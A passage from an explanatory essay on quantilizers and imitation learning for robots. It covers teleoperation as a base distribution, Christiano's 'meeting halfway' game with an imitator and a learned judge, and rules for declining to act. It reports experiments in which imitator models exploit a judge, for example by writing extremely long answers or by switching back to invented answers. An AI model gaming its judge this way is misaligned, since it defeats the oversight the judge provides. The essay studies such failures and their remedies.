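If a person steers the robot arm remotely, no matching is needed, because their commands have the same format as the machine's and a quantilizer can use them directly as its base distribution. Taylor's original bound then applies, so the expected harm is at most k/q, where k is the average harm of the person's commands. The predictor may still help to rank the commands, and its errors there can't break the bound. *Against mimicry* adds that the person may see things the machine's sensors miss, so the machine then has to predict the person's actions from its own sensor readings alone.

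Having people steer the robots is an ordinary way to collect robot data. For WorldEcho, operators steered two-armed robots to record 200 demonstrations of stacking cups and 200 of packing a box. For the cups, the operators wore gloves that tracked their fingers and controlled robot hands with 22 joints each.

The average harm k is now the average for a person operating a gripper, who will probably break more glasses than the same person using their hands. This reduces safety, but the household can measure the loss by watching. The supply of demonstrations is a tighter limit, since with 200 recordings and q = 0.01, the top slice contains only two. The machine also needs a learned model of the operator to act on a table that doesn't exactly match any recording, and such a model can give some probability to actions that no operator would take.

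Some machines are also too fast or too complicated for anyone to steer well. Christiano points out that robots already do things that would be very difficult for a person at the controls, and he expects the gap to widen. His remedy is again help from another AI system, which could handle the basic movements while the person directs it. Another of his essays, Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, describes a player who tells a video game character to "move to point X" and leaves the steps to the software. The person then makes higher-level choices, and the safety of the steps depends on the software.

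### Meeting halfway

In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, also on the website Arbital, Christiano proposes that the person should adapt to the machine. In the block-stacking example, the person could stack the blocks slowly. The robot could then copy the successful demonstrations, and failing every time would no longer be the best imitation.

Christiano describes the procedure as a game with three roles:

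- *Hugh* is a human who always completes the task and, as far as he can while doing so, tries to pass for the machine.
- *Arthur* is the AI system. It has no information about the task's purpose, and its training rewards it only for passing for Hugh.
- *Eva* is a second AI system, a judge that learns to tell Hugh's work from Arthur's.

If training reaches a point where Eva can't tell Arthur from Hugh, Arthur must be succeeding too, because Hugh always succeeds and Christiano assumes that Eva can tell success from failure. If training stalls before that, either Arthur can't find a way of working that passes for Hugh's, or Hugh can't find one that passes for Arthur's.

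Arthur therefore learns only what Christiano calls the "intersection" of their abilities, which can be much less than either can do alone. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, a system limited to the intersection can't move at all. In the dinner table example, Hugh could carry one glass at a time with a pair of tongs, but the household would lose the speed of carrying three plates on a forearm. The method doesn't help a machine that is better than people at something until the person has other AI systems to help with the demonstrations. Christiano hopes to extend the method in this way, but he is unsure how often it would work.

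He claims that nothing in the procedure is optimized, explicitly or implicitly, for any external consequence. Arthur is optimized to win a guessing game, and all the optimization toward finishing the task comes from Hugh's decisions. A carefully engineered catastrophe therefore seems much less likely. Hugh is also very unlikely to do anything catastrophic. If Eva can recognize a catastrophe, she will therefore attribute it to Arthur, and Arthur will learn to avoid it. The system can also reject any action that Eva thinks Arthur probably produced.

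The claim is most convincing when Eva judges the work itself. Christiano's example is a written explanation, which Eva can read before anyone acts on it. With a robot arm, she would recognize the metal gripper, so the designer has to hide both the robot and the human and show her something that either could have produced. If that is a picture of the cleared table, Arthur is being optimized for a consequence in the world after all, or at least for how it looks. Scratches that don't show in the picture don't count against Arthur, just as they don't count in matching by outcome. If Eva has to judge before the arm moves, someone must predict the picture, which again requires an outcome predictor.

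If Eva sees the motor commands instead, Hugh must issue motor commands too. The scheme then amounts to remote control, with the rule that the operator does only what the machine can learn to do.

### Whether the judge becomes the new target

Eva is a learned model, and Arthur's training searches for behaviour that Eva accepts. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano warns that if Eva trains only against Arthur's latest strategy, the two can cycle forever, with Eva losing every time. He recommends training Eva against all of Arthur's past strategies.

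Experiments with language models support both the worry and the remedy. In these experiments, a small model learns to imitate a larger one from its written answers. A judge learns to tell the two models' answers apart, and the small model earns a reward when the judge mistakes its answers for the larger model's. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), when the judge stopped learning, the small model began to exploit it after about 300 training steps by writing extremely long answers. Training stayed stable for thousands of steps when the judge kept learning.

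Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, tested training the judge on older examples as well as new ones. In their example, a model switches from invented answers to unhelpful refusals. A judge trained only on the latest answers gradually loses its ability to detect inventions, so the model can go back to inventing. When Ma and colleagues filled half of each training batch with earlier but still recent answers, the judge's accuracy dropped below chance once instead of six times. The imitators also improved by one to two percentage points on average in comparisons scored by other models. *Right in the Right Way* (2026), which trains a judge on human demonstrations, keeps old examples for the same reason. It also pauses the judge's training whenever the judge becomes too accurate, in line with Christiano's remark that the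 two sides need to be roughly equal in skill.

A judge that keeps learning is harder to exploit than a fixed outcome predictor, which gives a false match the same score no matter how often it is used. Ma and colleagues prove that the ideal judge scores an answer by the logarithm of the ratio of how often the larger model gives it to how often the imitator does (or how often the mix of old and new imitators that the judge trains on does). If the imitator overuses a trick, the trick's score therefore falls. Once the imitator answers exactly as the larger model does, every answer scores the same, so there is nothing left to exploit.

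This correction works on common errors but can miss rare ones. If Arthur does something disastrous once in 10,000 attempts, Eva will hardly ever see it in training, and her score will barely reflect it. Finding such errors takes about as many samples as the random trials described above would need. The correction also stops after training unless people keep supplying demonstrations. Christiano's version collects new ones occasionally. The system pauses before acting, Hugh works out what he would do, without seeing Arthur's choice, and Eva tries to tell whose choice is whose.

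Rejecting every action that Eva attributes to Arthur makes her a filter too. When few of Arthur's actions pass, she has the same weakness as the outcome predictor.

The demonstrators in these experiments, whether a larger model or people, didn't adjust their work to suit the imitator, so the experiments didn't test the idea of meeting halfway. There is evidence that a learned judge can remain reliable for a while under sustained optimization.

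### Declining to act

When real matches are very rare, a machine can also leave the table alone and tell someone. In the derivation from average error, Taylor already recommends doing nothing if the guaranteed value is negative for every q.

The designer can use the acceptance rate p to decide when the machine should stop. Let e be the share of unsuitable proposals that the predictor wrongly accepts. The fraction b can't exceed e, so the false share of the base can't exceed e/p. To keep that share to at most s, the machine should act only when p is at least e/s. In the table example, e was one in 100,000, so keeping the false share of the base to 0.1% requires the filter to accept at least 1% of proposals. It accepted only 0.011%, so the arm should have declined to act. Limiting false matches to 0.1% of the choices at q = 0.1 would require the filter to accept at least 10%.

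The software can measure p without moving the arm, but e is harder to measure. To show that e is below one in 100,000, an engineer would need about 300,000 error-free trials on unsuitable movements, many of which would be wild swings near the glasses. e may also be higher on unusual evenings, when the table holds objects that the predictor has rarely seen. That would make the rule least reliable when it is most needed, although a sudden fall in p is still a useful warning.

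Declining to act is safe only if inaction is safe. A robot arm that stops while holding a glass hasn't avoided the risk, so it needs to decide whether to decline before it picks anything up. A program that doses insulin can't safely decline by giving none. It has to hand over to a doctor or to a simpler trusted policy, so declining is only as safe as that fallback.

### Safety gained and ability lost

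| Remedy | What it changes | Safety gained | Ability lost or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random trials | Neither b nor p, but measures the false share | A statistical limit, valid until the system changes | Thousands of trials, more for a small q |
| Rejecting doubtful predictions | Lowers b and p | Fewer false matches, but confident errors remain | Some real matches |
| Retraining on selected actions | Lowers b | Fewer of the errors that selection favours, with no guarantee of convergence | Real trials, some of them harmful, and a new safety test |
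| Human at the controls | No predictor in the matching | The original bound, with the operator's average harm | Whatever a person can't steer the machine to do |
| Meeting halfway | A judge in place of the predictor | No direct optimization for results if the judge sees the work itself | Whatever the person and the machine can't both do in the same way |
| Declining to act | Acts only when p is high enough | A limit on the false share if e is known | The tasks with the fewest real matches |

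Remote control is the best remedy where a person can do the job tolerably well through the machine, as is probably true of clearing a table. It is the only one of these remedies that restores the original bound without a new assumption about a learned matcher or judge, but it does so only if the machine samples from the operator's recorded commands or from a very good model of them.

Where a person can't steer the machine, it makes sense to combine the other remedies. An engineer would first improve the proposals to raise p, then retrain the predictor on real outcomes, reject doubtful predictions, and finally run the random trials. The machine would decline whenever p fell too low. Each step except the trials reduces ability or causes some harm, and the trials are needed to get a measured limit from the rest. A company could accept this for a modest q and a false match that breaks a few glasses.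 If a false match could kill someone, the number of trials and the harm they might do both count against matching by outcome, and the machine should either stay under human control or not do the task.
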